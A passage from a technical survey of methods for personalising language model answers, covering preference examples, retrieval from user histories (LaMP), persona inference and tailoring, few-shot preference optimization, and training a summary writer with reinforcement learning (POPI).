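One experiment gave the model a short history of the user's preferences. For each user, a program found five prompts similar to the test prompt. Of the eight answers to each prompt, it labelled the user's highest-scoring answer "liked" and the lowest-scoring "disliked". The model received one, three or five of these examples before it wrote. The examples contained liked answers alone, disliked answers alone, both together, or disliked answers falsely labelled as liked.

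Liked answers alone gave the best results, ahead of liked and disliked answers together. This is a problem for the view that examples preserve information, because a choice is informative only when the model can compare the two answers. Ruth's bread pair is evidence about bullets only if the prompt includes the answer she rejected. Zollo and colleagues conclude that the model can imitate a good answer but has trouble using the difference between two. The wording of the prompt may have added to the difficulty, since their published template labels the examples "liked" and "disliked" but then refers to "winning" and "losing" responses in the instruction.

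The model did better with every kind of example, including the mislabelled ones, than with none. The researchers acknowledge a confound here, because all eight models that supplied the examples are stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model that received them. Any example therefore shows that model what a better answer looks like, regardless of who liked it, so the gain over no examples mixes personalisation with general improvement.

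One comparison avoids the confound. Disliked answers helped more when they were labelled as disliked than when they were labelled as liked. The text was the same, so the strength of its source cannot explain the difference, and the model must have used the label. But the label may have carried little information about the individual user. Reward models partly agree on which answers are poor, and avoiding a poor answer would help with any user. The experiment did not include a condition that replaced each user's favourite answer with another user's favourite answer to the same prompt, which would have separated the effect of individual preference from that of general answer quality.

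### Borrowing from similar users

A system that relies on past choices has no relevant ones to show the model when a user is new or raises a new subject. Recommender systems have the same problem, called the cold-start problem, and usually handle it by using the choices of people with similar tastes. If Ruth has never asked about tenancy law, the system can show the model which answers on tenancy law pleased people who choose as she does.

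The second PersonalLLM experiment tried this. Each test user had a history of five random prompts, which might have no bearing on the test prompt. The researchers also created 10,000 past users with 50 judged prompts each. The program worked in four steps:

1. It represented each user by a vector computed from their liked and disliked answers.
2. It found the 20 past users whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction to the test user's.
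3. It pooled their histories, which gave about 1,000 judged prompts.
4. It picked the three prompts closest to the test prompt and showed the model the answers that those past users had liked.

The researchers tried three kinds of vector. The best was the average, across prompts, of the direction from the disliked answer to the liked one. Subtraction probably helps because both answers cover the same subject, so most of the content cancels and the difference in manner remains. Disliked answers were therefore useful in calculating the vector, although they had not helped when the language model had to compare them with the liked answers itself.

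With this vector, borrowed examples beat the user's own random ones, but Zollo and colleagues describe the gain as small. The gain may come from relevance rather than shared taste, because the borrowed examples were on the right subject and the user's own often were not. Relevant examples from randomly chosen users might have done as well. However, one kind of vector worked better than the other two, although all three drew relevant examples from equally large pools, which is some evidence that similarity between users matters.

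The small gain is more discouraging because these conditions were easy. With ten dominant tastes and 10,000 past users, the database held around 1,000 people with nearly the same tastes as a typical test user. Real people are unlikely to fall into ten groups. Zollo and colleagues note that in a field such as medicine, privacy may also rule out putting one person's questions into another person's prompt.

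### Searching a longer history

When a user has hundreds of past items, the system has to choose which ones the model will read. The standard approach is retrieval, which means searching the history for the items that best match the new request. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2024), in *LaMP*, set out the method and a benchmark for it. For a request x from a user with history P_u, the finished prompt is

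φ_p( x, R( φ_q(x), P_u, k ) ).

The function φ_q turns the request into a search query, the retriever R returns the k best matches from the history, and φ_p combines them with the request. The language model can stay frozen.

Salemi and colleagues compared several retrievers. BM25 ranks items by the words they share with the query. Contriever turns each text into a vector and ranks items by how close their vectors are to the query's, so it can match "boiler" with "heating". A third retriever takes the newest items, and a fourth picks items at random.

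The same idea works with signals other than finished texts. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, a program searches the abstracts a participant has already read for the one or two most similar to the new one. It then adds the terms the participant found unfamiliar or the questions they asked. The prompt includes an instruction to use these signals for vocabulary and depth, and to take facts only from the new abstract. Without such an instruction, content from an old item could leak into the new answer.

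LaMP has seven tasks, including choosing which of two papers a researcher will cite, tagging films as a particular user would, and writing email subject lines or paper titles in the user's style. The target is always something the user did or wrote, so LaMP tests whether a model can imitate the user, which is not quite the same as pleasing a reader such as Ruth.

The benchmark does include a control that PersonalLLM lacks, an item taken at random from any user's history. The table shows some results for a 250-million-parameter model that Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned on each task and gave one past item. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. The last column shows the better of the BM25 and Contriever results.

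| Task | No item | Random item, any user | Random item, same user | Best match, same user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 51.8% | 53.9% | 59.8% | 68.8% |
| Tagging a film (accuracy) | 46.8% | 44.2% | 49.7% | 53.6% |
| Email subject (ROUGE-1) | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.440 |

For emails, nearly half of the total gain came from showing the model any email with its subject line, even one from a stranger. For citations, most of the gain depended on showing the right item from the right user. For paper titles, showing a random item from the author's own history was slightly worse than showing no item.

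Salemi and colleagues report average relative gains across the benchmark of 23.5% for the fine-tuned model and 12.2% for a larger frozen one. With frozen models, retrieval reduced performance on one task, rephrasing a tweet in the user's style, where ROUGE-1 fell from 0.453 to 0.448.

### How many past items help

Later work has concentrated on choosing items better. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) uses the quality of the finished output as feedback on which items to choose, since the item with the closest wording may not be the most useful. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues train a small controller that can choose no items or add them one at a time, stopping when it predicts that another would not help enough to justify including it.

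They first tested a frozen Qwen3.5-9B with a fixed number of records on six of the LaMP tasks. On an index that combines the tasks, quality rose from 96.2 with no records to 98.7 with five, then fell to 97.9 with ten. Although average quality improved, 23.2% of outputs were worse with five records than with none, and 31.7% were worse with ten.

*PersonaFactor* (2026) found a similar pattern on LaMP-QA, a related question-answering benchmark. Performance rose quickly with the first few history items and then levelled off, with small dips that the paper attributes to irrelevant or conflicting preferences.

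Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit is personal by replacing a user's records with other people's, matched on features such as task, subject, length and relevance to the request. They measured how much each set of records raised the log-probability per token of the text the user actually produced. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 and the matched records by 0.024, about 60% as much. Some of the gain from other people's records may reflect tastes shared by people who write about the same things, but much of it is probably the ordinary benefit of a good worked example. The researchers found suitable matches for 87.5% of the records, so the comparison leaves out the most unusual ones, which may also be the most personal.

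The controller beat eight other retrieval methods on every task while using an average of 510 tokens of history, compared with 931 for five records retrieved by Contriever. The margins were modest. On film tags, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 52.1% for the next-best method and 50.2% for BM25.

Training on a task has also helped more than better selection in some cases. On the split of LaMP that tests users' later items, the fine-tuned model from 2024 had best scores of 71.4% on citations and 66.1% on film tags. The frozen model from 2026, with about 36 times as many parameters and the new controller, scored 68.6% and 53.9%. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues also removed near-duplicates of the target from the histories. The newer system did better on headlines and tweets, but for the two classification tasks, learning from many other people's tags and citations seems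 to have helped more than choosing better from the user's own.

### When no past item fits

A retriever returns the highest-ranked examples it has, even if none are relevant. If Ruth asks about a tenancy agreement and has previously asked only about heat pumps and bread, a system with k = 1 will still return one of those two examples. The model then reads an irrelevant example with an instruction to follow it.

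Relevance is also a poor guide to a user's preferences, because BM25 and Contriever match the subject of a request, and much of what people like in an answer has little to do with subject. For a question about boilers, both would retrieve the ambiguous pair about heat pumps rather than the more informative pair about bread.

Models can now read much longer prompts, so a developer might skip retrieval and include the user's whole history. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) tests this option alongside retrieval and written profiles. When the whole history doesn't fit in the prompt, *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) keeps the newest items that do. But more history does not always help. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which predicts whether a message will persuade a given person, got substantially worse results from raw history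 than from profiles written for the task. In some cases, adding records lowered accuracy further.

Even a perfect search may not be enough. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tests agents that use a person's browsing history to act for them on the web. One agent received the raw records of exactly the past sessions that each request called for. On requests that referred to a particular past episode, it still did worse than an agent using PACMEM, a system that reorganises the history into memories. *PersonaTrail* concludes that the obstacle is how the history is represented. Written profiles also did badly on these requests.

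When the user's history has no good match, the system has three main options. It can show the model no past choices, as the controller in *Less Is Personal* may do. It can also search the histories of similar users, as the 2025 method CFRAG does, according to Liu and colleagues. Or it can use a general description of the user, since "likes everyday words" applies to tenancy agreements as well as to heat pumps.

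*Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) was an early study combining a written summary with retrieved items. Its small model had such a short context window that the summary left room for only one retrieved item. The study used LaMP's new-user split to address cold start, but the split is a weak test of it because "new" only means absent from the training data. On six of the seven tasks, these users' histories still average more than 80 items, although the length varies widely between users.

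*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, is closer to real use. Its results suggest that a profile and the conversation so far contain some of the same information, and that the profile is most useful before the conversation has revealed much about the user.

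## Training a model to follow personas: Persona Inference and Persona Tailoring

A description of Ruth or a copy of her past choices helps only if the generator acts on it. Some researchers doubt that an ordinary model does this reliably and argue that developers should train the generator to follow descriptions of users.

### From neglected preferences to overused ones

In 2025, much of the evidence for this view came from PrefEval, a benchmark that Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* Each item pairs a preference with a later question, and an ordinary answer to that question would probably violate the preference. For example, a user who has said "I don't like jazz" asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. PrefEval has 1,000 such items on 20 everyday topics, each in three forms: the user states the preference outright, reveals it by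 accepting or refusing options, or mentions it in passing while discussing something else. Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question.

After ten turns of unrelated conversation (about 3,000 tokens), most models followed the user's preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. Adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised the rate on restaurant questions from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 7% to 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 50% to 98% for o1-preview. Gemini could evidently find and use the preference, but rarely did so without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, though o1-preview still reached 98%.

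Fine-tuning could make a model follow preferences without being reminded. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer questions with the reminder in its prompt, then trained it to give the same answers without the reminder. On topics absent from the training data, the trained model followed preferences more often than the original model did with retrieval. Training with ten turns of unrelated conversation also improved its answers after 70 turns.

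All of these models are now old, and newer tests give different results. In *BenchPreS* (2026), all ten models could recall every target preference when asked, so their errors came mainly from deciding when to apply one. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, which tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among others, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models still struggle with long conversations and unstated preferences. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's ability. If a user dislikes something and three of the four options contain it, a model that has missed the preference can still pick the right option because it differs from the others.

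The most recent models often make the opposite mistake and apply a preference where it does not belong. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which called for the preference. In one example, a user at a market wants help choosing a drink, and the stored preference is for hand-poured coffee from a single origin and nothing else. In one version the user can afford it, and in the other the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user with too little credit to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of answer pairs applied the preference in both situations, and only 3.6% to 18.3% were correct in both.

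The scoring is strict, because Lu and colleagues count even implicit reliance on a preference as using it and exclude answers that offer one suggestion for each situation. The contrast with PrefEval is also partly due to the set-up. PairPref gives the model a list of memories with an instruction to use them when relevant, which is closer to PrefEval's reminder than to its plain conversations. But PrefEval could not have detected overuse, because every question called for the preference. A model that always applied it would have got full marks, so training for such a test could make overuse worse.

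### Inferring who would prefer an answer

To train a generator to follow descriptions, a developer needs examples that combine a prompt, a description of a user and an answer that suits that user. Ordinary preference data contains prompts and answers but no descriptions. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) adds them with a method called Persona Inference (PI).

PI relies on abduction, which means reasoning from an outcome to something that would explain it. Someone who sees wet pavements in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight is reasoning abductively. In PI, the outcome is a preference for one answer over another, and the explanation is a persona:

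PI(p, r_1, r_2) → P_1

Here p is the prompt, r_1 and r_2 are the two answers, and P_1 describes a person who would prefer r_1. Balepur and colleagues run PI twice on each preference pair, swapping the answers the second time so that the model has to explain why someone might prefer the answer the real user rejected.

The prompt contains five worked examples and instructs the model to write one short sentence in the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". The instructions are to describe high-level traits and leave out specific details of the answers, because a persona that repeated the answer would not explain the preference. For the heat-pump pair, the model might write "The user is a beginner and prefers quick explanations in plain words" for the short answer and "The user is technically minded and prefers thorough, organised detail" for the long one.

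Describing a person who would like the rejected answer makes sense because that answer can still suit somebody, even though standard training treats it as worse for everyone. In Balepur and colleagues' example, a user asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer a direct answer, but a practical person might choose the rejected one because it also explains how to package the brownies.

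PI explains a single comparison rather than profiling a particular person. If Ruth chose the short heat-pump answer, the persona for the long answer describes someone who disagrees with her, and even the persona for the short one may give a reason that wasn't hers. These mismatches matter less for training than for answering Ruth, because a training example only has to pair a description with an answer that such a person would like. If Ruth is an engineer in a hurry, a persona describing a beginner is wrong about her, but the generator can still learn from it how to answer beginners.

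### Checking the personas

Balepur and colleagues tested nine models on four datasets. BeaverTails contains advice questions, Stanford Human Preferences contains Reddit posts, Anthropic HHH contains conversations with an assistant, and Mnemonic contains memory aids for learning vocabulary. To test a persona, they gave it to GPT-4o with the question and both answers, and GPT-4o picked the answer this person would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the answer it was supposed to explain.

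Llama-405B, the largest open model in the test, wrote accurate personas 91% of the time. Its accuracy for rejected answers was only 6 percentage points lower than for chosen ones. Three PhD students, two of them authors, judged 100 of the cases GPT-4o had judged and agreed with it 90% of the time.

The test shows that a persona identifies the right answer, which is easier than giving a good reason for preferring it. If one answer is short and the other long, "prefers concise answers" identifies the short one without explaining why someone would prefer it. Many BeaverTails personas seem to have this limitation. The words most typical of personas for chosen answers include "meticulous" and "multiple", while the words most typical of personas for rejected answers include "to-the-point" and "concise". An overlooked need can therefore be as ordinary as Ruth's taste for short answers, which would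 often put her in the minority in BeaverTails.

PhD students also rated 80 BeaverTails personas written by GPT-4o and Llama-405B. They found most of the personas plausible, whether they explained a chosen or a rejected answer, but expected those for rejected answers to fit slightly fewer people. The raters agreed only moderately on how many people a persona would fit, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These ratings are only indirect evidence of uncommon but real needs, because the raters were estimating how many such people exist and the datasets do not record why the original users made their choices.

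### Training on the personas

Persona Tailoring (PT) does the reverse of PI. Given a prompt and a persona, a model has to produce a suitable answer:

PT(p, P) → r

Llama-405B writes the personas, and the much smaller Llama-8B learns to use them. Balepur and colleagues tried three methods. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and shows it five examples, each with a prompt, a persona and a chosen answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer given the prompt and persona. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model and applies the loss from the first section, with x now standing for the prompt and persona together.

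The three datasets used for this stage supplied about 3,800 training and validation examples in total. Balepur and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains an adapter. All users share this adapter, and the system still receives information about each user as text. PI as published therefore learns no parameters for Ruth but does train the model that takes her persona as input. This makes it only partly non-parametric, and the trained versions are not plug-and-play either.

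### Personalisation against quality

Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, compared the resulting answers on personalisation and quality. For personalisation, its prompt included the persona, and it chose the answer that fitted the persona better. For quality, its prompt included only the question and the answers. It compared each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if Prometheus chose it both times.

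Balepur and colleagues combine the two results into one score, ΔPQ. If p_test and p_base are the shares of personalisation comparisons that the new model and the baseline win, and q_test and q_base are the same for quality, then

p_win = p_test / (p_test + p_base) and q_win = q_test / (q_test + q_base)

ΔPQ = ½ [ (p_win − 0.5) / 0.5 + (q_win − 0.5) / 0.5 ].

The published scores are multiplied by 100, so 0 means the two models win equally often and 100 means the new model wins every comparison that is not a tie. The table compares each method against the same method without personas.

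| Method | BeaverTails | Anthropic HHH | Mnemonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +46.3 | +2.5 | +20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +12.3 | +9.3 | +20.5 |
| DPO | +36.8 | +8.4 | +28.6 |

For these tests, the researchers took each persona from the most similar question in the training data, because a persona inferred from the test question's own answers could reveal which one was chosen. For a question about hacking someone's identity, for example, such a persona described a user who wanted advice on self-protection, which the chosen answer provided.

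On BeaverTails, the DPO version won 72.1% of the personalisation comparisons and lost 9.6%. On quality, it won 36.7% and lost 38.9%. This makes p_win 0.88 and q_win 0.49, which gives a ΔPQ of +36.8. On Anthropic HHH, the same method won 25.4% of the quality comparisons and lost 49.4%, but its gains in personalisation kept ΔPQ positive. Some loss of measured quality is expected, since a judge that has not seen the persona may find a brief answer thin even when the user wants brevity. However, ΔPQ can also be positive when quality has really fallen.

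The table also provides little evidence about whether training is necessary, because the baselines were not given a persona. In a fairer comparison, Balepur and colleagues gave the persona to an ordinary DPO model too. For BeaverTails and Anthropic HHH, they wrote it into the prompt as a first-person statement. Averaged over all conditions, the model trained with personas won 45.8% of the personalisation comparisons and lost 26.7%. On quality, it won 39.3% and lost 31.5%, and its ΔPQ was +18.4.

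Balepur and colleagues report a larger average gain for personas inferred from rejected answers (23.7) than for those inferred from chosen answers (13.4). The five published scores for rejected answers average 23.3, slightly below the reported figure. Their explanation for the larger gain is that ordinary DPO already learns what most users want, so training with personas adds more for people with uncommon needs.

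This pattern comes almost entirely from Anthropic HHH. On the other two datasets, the average gain was 17.5 for personas from rejected answers and 18.2 for those from chosen answers. On HHH, models also repeated themselves until they reached the length limit in about 20% of cases. Without these outputs, the two HHH scores for rejected-answer personas were +14.4 and +20.2, while the two for chosen-answer personas were −10.4 and −11.9. Persona training thus helped with uncommon needs on HHH but did worse than ordinary DPO on common ones.

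A rejected answer can reveal a real need without meeting it well. A student might like whimsical memory aids, for example, but the rejected one may still be a poor one. On Mnemonic, training the DPO version on chosen answers gave a ΔPQ of +28.6 with one set of test personas and +25.9 with the other. Training it on rejected answers and their personas gave −24.5 and −19.6. The main models therefore learn only from chosen answers, and the personas from rejected answers serve as a harder test.

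### How far to trust the judge

Two of the authors checked Prometheus on 50 personalisation comparisons. It matched their averaged verdict 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among a win, a loss and a tie. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 75%.

If the judge's mistakes are random, they pull the win rates towards an even split, and the real gains are larger than the reported ones. Systematic mistakes would be more worrying. For example, a judge might reward an answer for repeating words from the persona ("here is a quick, practical plan"), even if the advice is no more useful to that person, and running more comparisons would not correct this.

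The human study is a partial check on the judge's results, and its findings were in the same direction. Eight students wrote 144 personas for twelve questions and rated the answers from 1 to 5. On BeaverTails, they rated answers from the model trained with personas as significantly more personalised than those from ordinary DPO, and not clearly worse at answering the question. On HHH, the gain in personalisation was small and the model answered the question slightly less well.

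Each student wrote three personas for each question, so many of the personas were probably roles rather than self-descriptions. In that case, the students were rating how well an answer fitted a written persona, which is easier to judge than whether it suited their own taste. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a relevant persona, and that irrelevant or harmful ones can spoil the answers. Because the students wrote every persona for a particular question, the training examples never require the model to ignore a persona, which is the skill that the 2026 models lacked in PairPref.

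A large model may not need this training. Balepur and colleagues gave an unmodified Llama-405B the same personas and compared it with their trained 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was about level on BeaverTails, with a ΔPQ of +2.3, and clearly ahead on Mnemonic, with +24.3. On HHH it won 83% of the quality comparisons. The researchers present the BeaverTails and Mnemonic results as a success for a model with less than 2% of the parameters. That is fair, but the results mainly support persona training as a way to compensate for a model's small size.

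### Learning from many users' choices

PI writes a separate persona for each comparison, so the generator gets no information about how one person's choices fit together. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), which trains the model on several choices by the same person and does not require a written description. Each training step puts a few of one user's preference pairs in the prompt and trains the model to favour the answer that user preferred in another pair. Over many users, the model should learn to infer a new person's taste from a few choices. Singh and colleagues call this meta-learning because it treats each user as a separate task. When Ruth uses the system, her pairs go into the prompt and no weights change.

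The main version of FSPO uses a loss called IPO, a relative of DPO:

loss = ( h − 1 / (2β) )²

Here h is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, divided by β, with x now containing the new prompt and the user's earlier pairs. This loss is smallest when h, the gap between the two answers, equals 1/(2β), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

The method needs several choices from each of many identifiable users. Singh and colleagues considered such data too hard to collect from people, so they used language models to generate more than a million preferences. For general questions, they created 1,500 users with different ages, genders and locations.

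The researchers took particular care to make the answers varied and the users consistent. To get varied answers, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question and write a separate answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might include watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. Users were inconsistent at first because their descriptions left too much open, so the same user might prefer vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to justify it.

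These additions reduced the average entropy of the simulated choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.69. This is roughly the difference between a user who makes the same choice 66% of the time and one who does so 97% of the time. The first section's rough estimate for real people was 80%, so FSPO trains on users who are more predictable than the people it is meant to serve.

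Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. GPT-4o compared answers using the simulated user's description. The table shows how often it preferred each method's answers to those the original model gave without any information about the user.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's pairs in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
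| FSPO with a generated description | 90.3% |
| Original model with the user's true description | 90.9% |

The comparison between the original model and FSPO suggests that a model can learn to use raw choices better. In the PersonalLLM experiments, a small untrained model gained nothing from seeing disliked answers beside liked ones, and FSPO trains directly on that contrast. However, ordinary IPO training accounts for 22.4 of the 32.6 percentage points by which FSPO exceeded an even split, so much of FSPO's advantage over the original model may come from better answers in general.

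The same problem affects the human study. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people online, collected some of their choices and showed them answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to a supervised fine-tuned model's 72.3% of the time. This is a more direct test than Balepur and colleagues' study, because the participants' own choices shaped the answers they judged. But the study did not compare FSPO with the ordinary IPO model, which had beaten the original model 72.4% of the time with simulated users, or show participants answers that FSPO had personalised for somebody else. Either comparison would have helped to separate the effect of fitting the user from that of better training.

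The variant with a generated description first describes the user based on their pairs, then answers using both the description and the pairs. During training, it learns to favour descriptions closer to the true one, which is possible only because each simulated user has a known description. It did almost exactly as well as the original model with the true description in its prompt.

That last result is evidence against the claim that a generator must be trained before it can use a description. A 3-billion-parameter model with no extra training won 90.9% of its comparisons when given an accurate description of the user. The judge read the same description, so real users would probably have been harder to please. In this experiment, though, the model could already follow a good description, and writing one from a handful of choices was harder.

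## Training the model that writes the description: POPI and PLUS

In the FSPO experiments, a small untrained model could follow an accurate description of a user but had more trouble writing one. SynthesizeMe also uses an untrained model to write descriptions, then filters them. Other researchers argue that the model that writes the descriptions needs training, because an untrained one tends to produce text that would suit almost anybody. They reward this model when its descriptions help a second model predict or produce what the user prefers.

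Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues complain that language models often infer "broad and generic preferences". ELIX, one of the datasets that Singh and colleagues built for FSPO, provides some examples. Its simulated users want scientific topics explained at one of five levels, from a child in elementary school to an expert. Given a few choices by a child, an untrained Llama 3.2 3B wrote more than 400 tokens of analysis and concluded that this user preferred "formal and structured language", which is probably wrong. For a college student, it listed a preference for brief explanations directly above one for detailed information, so the summary cannot help a generator decide how long an answer should be.

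*RLPF* (2024) trained a summariser to condense a user's past activities. A frozen language model then predicted the user's later activities from the summary, and the summariser received a reward when the predictions were good. POPI, by Chen and colleagues, applies the same idea to users' choices between answers.

### One loss for the writer and the reader

All users share POPI's two models, an inference model that writes the summary z and a generator that reads it with the prompt x. A single loss judges them together:

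loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x, z) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x, z) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

This is the DPO loss from the first section, except that the generator, π, receives the summary and the fixed reference copy, π_ref, does not. Without a summary, an untrained generator matches the reference copy, so the loss is 0.693, as at the start of ordinary DPO. While the generator stays frozen, only the summary can move the loss away from that value.

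Suppose Ruth's summary is that she likes everyday words, and the program tests it on a new pair of answers about refrigerators, the plainer of which she preferred. The summary makes the generator more likely to write the plain answer and less likely to write the technical one. If the margin, which is the difference between the two log ratios, rises from 0 to 10, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to −log σ(1) = 0.313. A misleading summary that moved the margin to −10 would raise the loss to 1.313.

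A margin of 10 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 22,000, but if each answer has 200 tokens, the log-probability per token needs to shift by only 0.025 on average. Chen and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.01. With that setting, the same margin would lower the loss only to 0.644.

### How the writer learns from its own samples

Ordinary training works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This works for the generator because the loss depends smoothly on its probabilities. It fails for the writer because the generator receives only the words the program drew, not their probabilities. If a small change in the writer's weights raises the chance of the word "brief" from 30% to 31%, the program will usually draw the same word as before, and the loss won't change. When the program does draw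 a different word, the loss jumps, so there is never a slope for training to follow.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the negative of the loss as a reward and making well-rewarded text more probable. POPI uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The inference model writes eight summaries from the same user's signals, and the program scores all eight on the same preference pair. The advantage of summary k is

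A_k = R_k − (R_1 + … + R_8) / 8,

where R_k is its reward. Standard GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven summaries leave the loss at 0.693 and one lowers it to 0.313, the average reward is −0.646. The good summary then has an advantage of 0.333 and each of the others has −0.048. Training makes the words of the good summary more probable in that context and the words of the others slightly less so. If all eight score the same, the group teaches the model nothing.

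Two safeguards limit how far the model moves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, give the term that GRPO maximises for each token as

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the summary, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a well-rewarded token's probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, raising it further doesn't increase the objective until the model writes new samples. The other safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the inference model and its original version. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The penalty discourages the model from writing in a private code that happens to change the generator's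 probabilities.

In POPI's training data, every example comes from a different user, so the rewards for each group of summaries depend on a single choice. One choice is a poor test of a summary, because "Prefers short answers" can earn a high reward just because the preferred answer in that pair happened to be short. SynthesizeMe has the same weakness, but there the chance result determines what goes into Ruth's own persona. In POPI it only slightly changes a model that all users share, and over 20,000 users and 160,000 sampled summaries, much of the effect of chance should average out.

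The writer learns any regular pattern in the training population, because such patterns do not cancel out. This is partly the purpose of training, since preference attribution depends on assumptions about what people tend to want, and the writer gets those assumptions from whoever supplied the data. ELIX users differ only in their level of education, so a writer trained on them would probably attribute Ruth's choice of the short heat-pump answer to simple language, even if her real objection was to the bullet points.

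### Splitting the loss in two

Chen and colleagues show that the loss combines two quantities, the generator's error and the usefulness of the summary. Let c stand for the user's choice between the two answers. P(c | x, z) is the true probability of that choice among users with this prompt and summary, P(c | x) is the probability for the prompt alone, and P_π(c | x, z) is the probability that the generator implies, which is the σ term in the loss. For a single choice,

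−log P_π(c | x, z) = log [P(c | x, z) / P_π(c | x, z)] + log [1 / P(c | x)] − log [P(c | x, z) / P(c | x)].

Everything on the right cancels except the term on the left. Averaging each part over users and choices gives

average loss = KL( P(c | x, z) ‖ P_π(c | x, z) ) + H(c | x) − I(c ; z | x).

The KL term is the generator's error, which is zero when the generator's probabilities given the summary are exactly right. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the choice given only the prompt, and training doesn't change it. I is the mutual information between the choice and the summary, or how much the summary reduces that uncertainty.

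Suppose users split evenly over a pair of answers, so that H is 0.693, and a perfect reader of the summaries could predict 80% of their choices. The remaining uncertainty is 0.500, so I is 0.193. If the generator puts the probability at 73% when it should be 80%, its error is 0.013, and the loss is 0.013 + 0.693 − 0.193 = 0.513. Real people may be no more consistent than this, according to the rough estimate in the first section, and if so, no summary could bring the average loss on such questions much below 0.50.

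Training rewards a summary only for information that the prompt lacks. If Ruth's question already shows that she is a beginner, adding "is a beginner" to the summary does not increase the reward on that question.

Chen and colleagues point out that the writer also affects the generator's error, because it supplies the text that the generator has to interpret. The split therefore doesn't give each model a separate task. The writer can lower the loss by telling the generator more about the user or by finding phrases to which this particular generator responds strongly, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

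### Freezing the generator

POPI deals with this by training in two stages. The first stage trains only the writer and keeps the generator frozen. The second, which is optional, fine-tunes the generator on the finished summaries by ordinary gradient descent.

Because the generator is frozen, the writer has to produce text that an ordinary language model already understands, which keeps the summaries usable with other models. However, the writer may leave out details that a trained generator could have used but the frozen one cannot. Results on AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, are consistent with such a loss. A generator trained on users' raw signals identified the preferred comment 74.6% of the time in the mixed test set, compared with 71.1% for the full two-stage POPI.

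Chen and colleagues also tried alternating between the two stages, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama for both models. For the win rates below, GPT-4o used the user's true description to compare each answer with one from the original, unpersonalised model.

| Training | Summary length (tokens) | Win rate, original generator | Win rate, trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer first, then generator | 223 | 52.5% | 58.1% |
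| Alternating | 2,048 | 17.0% | 54.6% |

After alternating training, the pair still worked together, but the summaries harmed the performance of a generator that had not trained with them. The summaries averaged 2,047.95 tokens, so nearly all of them probably hit a limit of 2,048, and the text may have degenerated. The experiment is good evidence against this unconstrained form of joint training. A cap or penalty on length might help, and Chen and colleagues suggest constrained joint training as future work.

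In the main experiments, which used 3-billion-parameter models, the second stage raised the win rate from 55.4% to 70.1% on Roleplay, whose simulated users have long, detailed personas. It also raised the win rate from 81.0% to 88.1% on Review, whose users differ in whether they like positive or negative reviews and how concise they want them. It made almost no difference on ELIX (63.8% and 64.0%). Some of the gain on Roleplay probably didn't come from better summaries, since fine-tuning the generator with untrained summaries also raised the win rate there, from 39.4% to 53.5%.

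### Shorter summaries and better ones

The table shows the results of the first stage, with the generator frozen. Each user supplied four preference pairs on ELIX and Review, and eight on Roleplay.

| Dataset | Length, untrained writer | Length, POPI | Win rate, untrained writer | Win rate, POPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 536 | 53 | 47.4% | 63.8% |
| Review | 535 | 321 | 57.7% | 81.0% |
| Roleplay | 529 | 200 | 39.4% | 55.4% |

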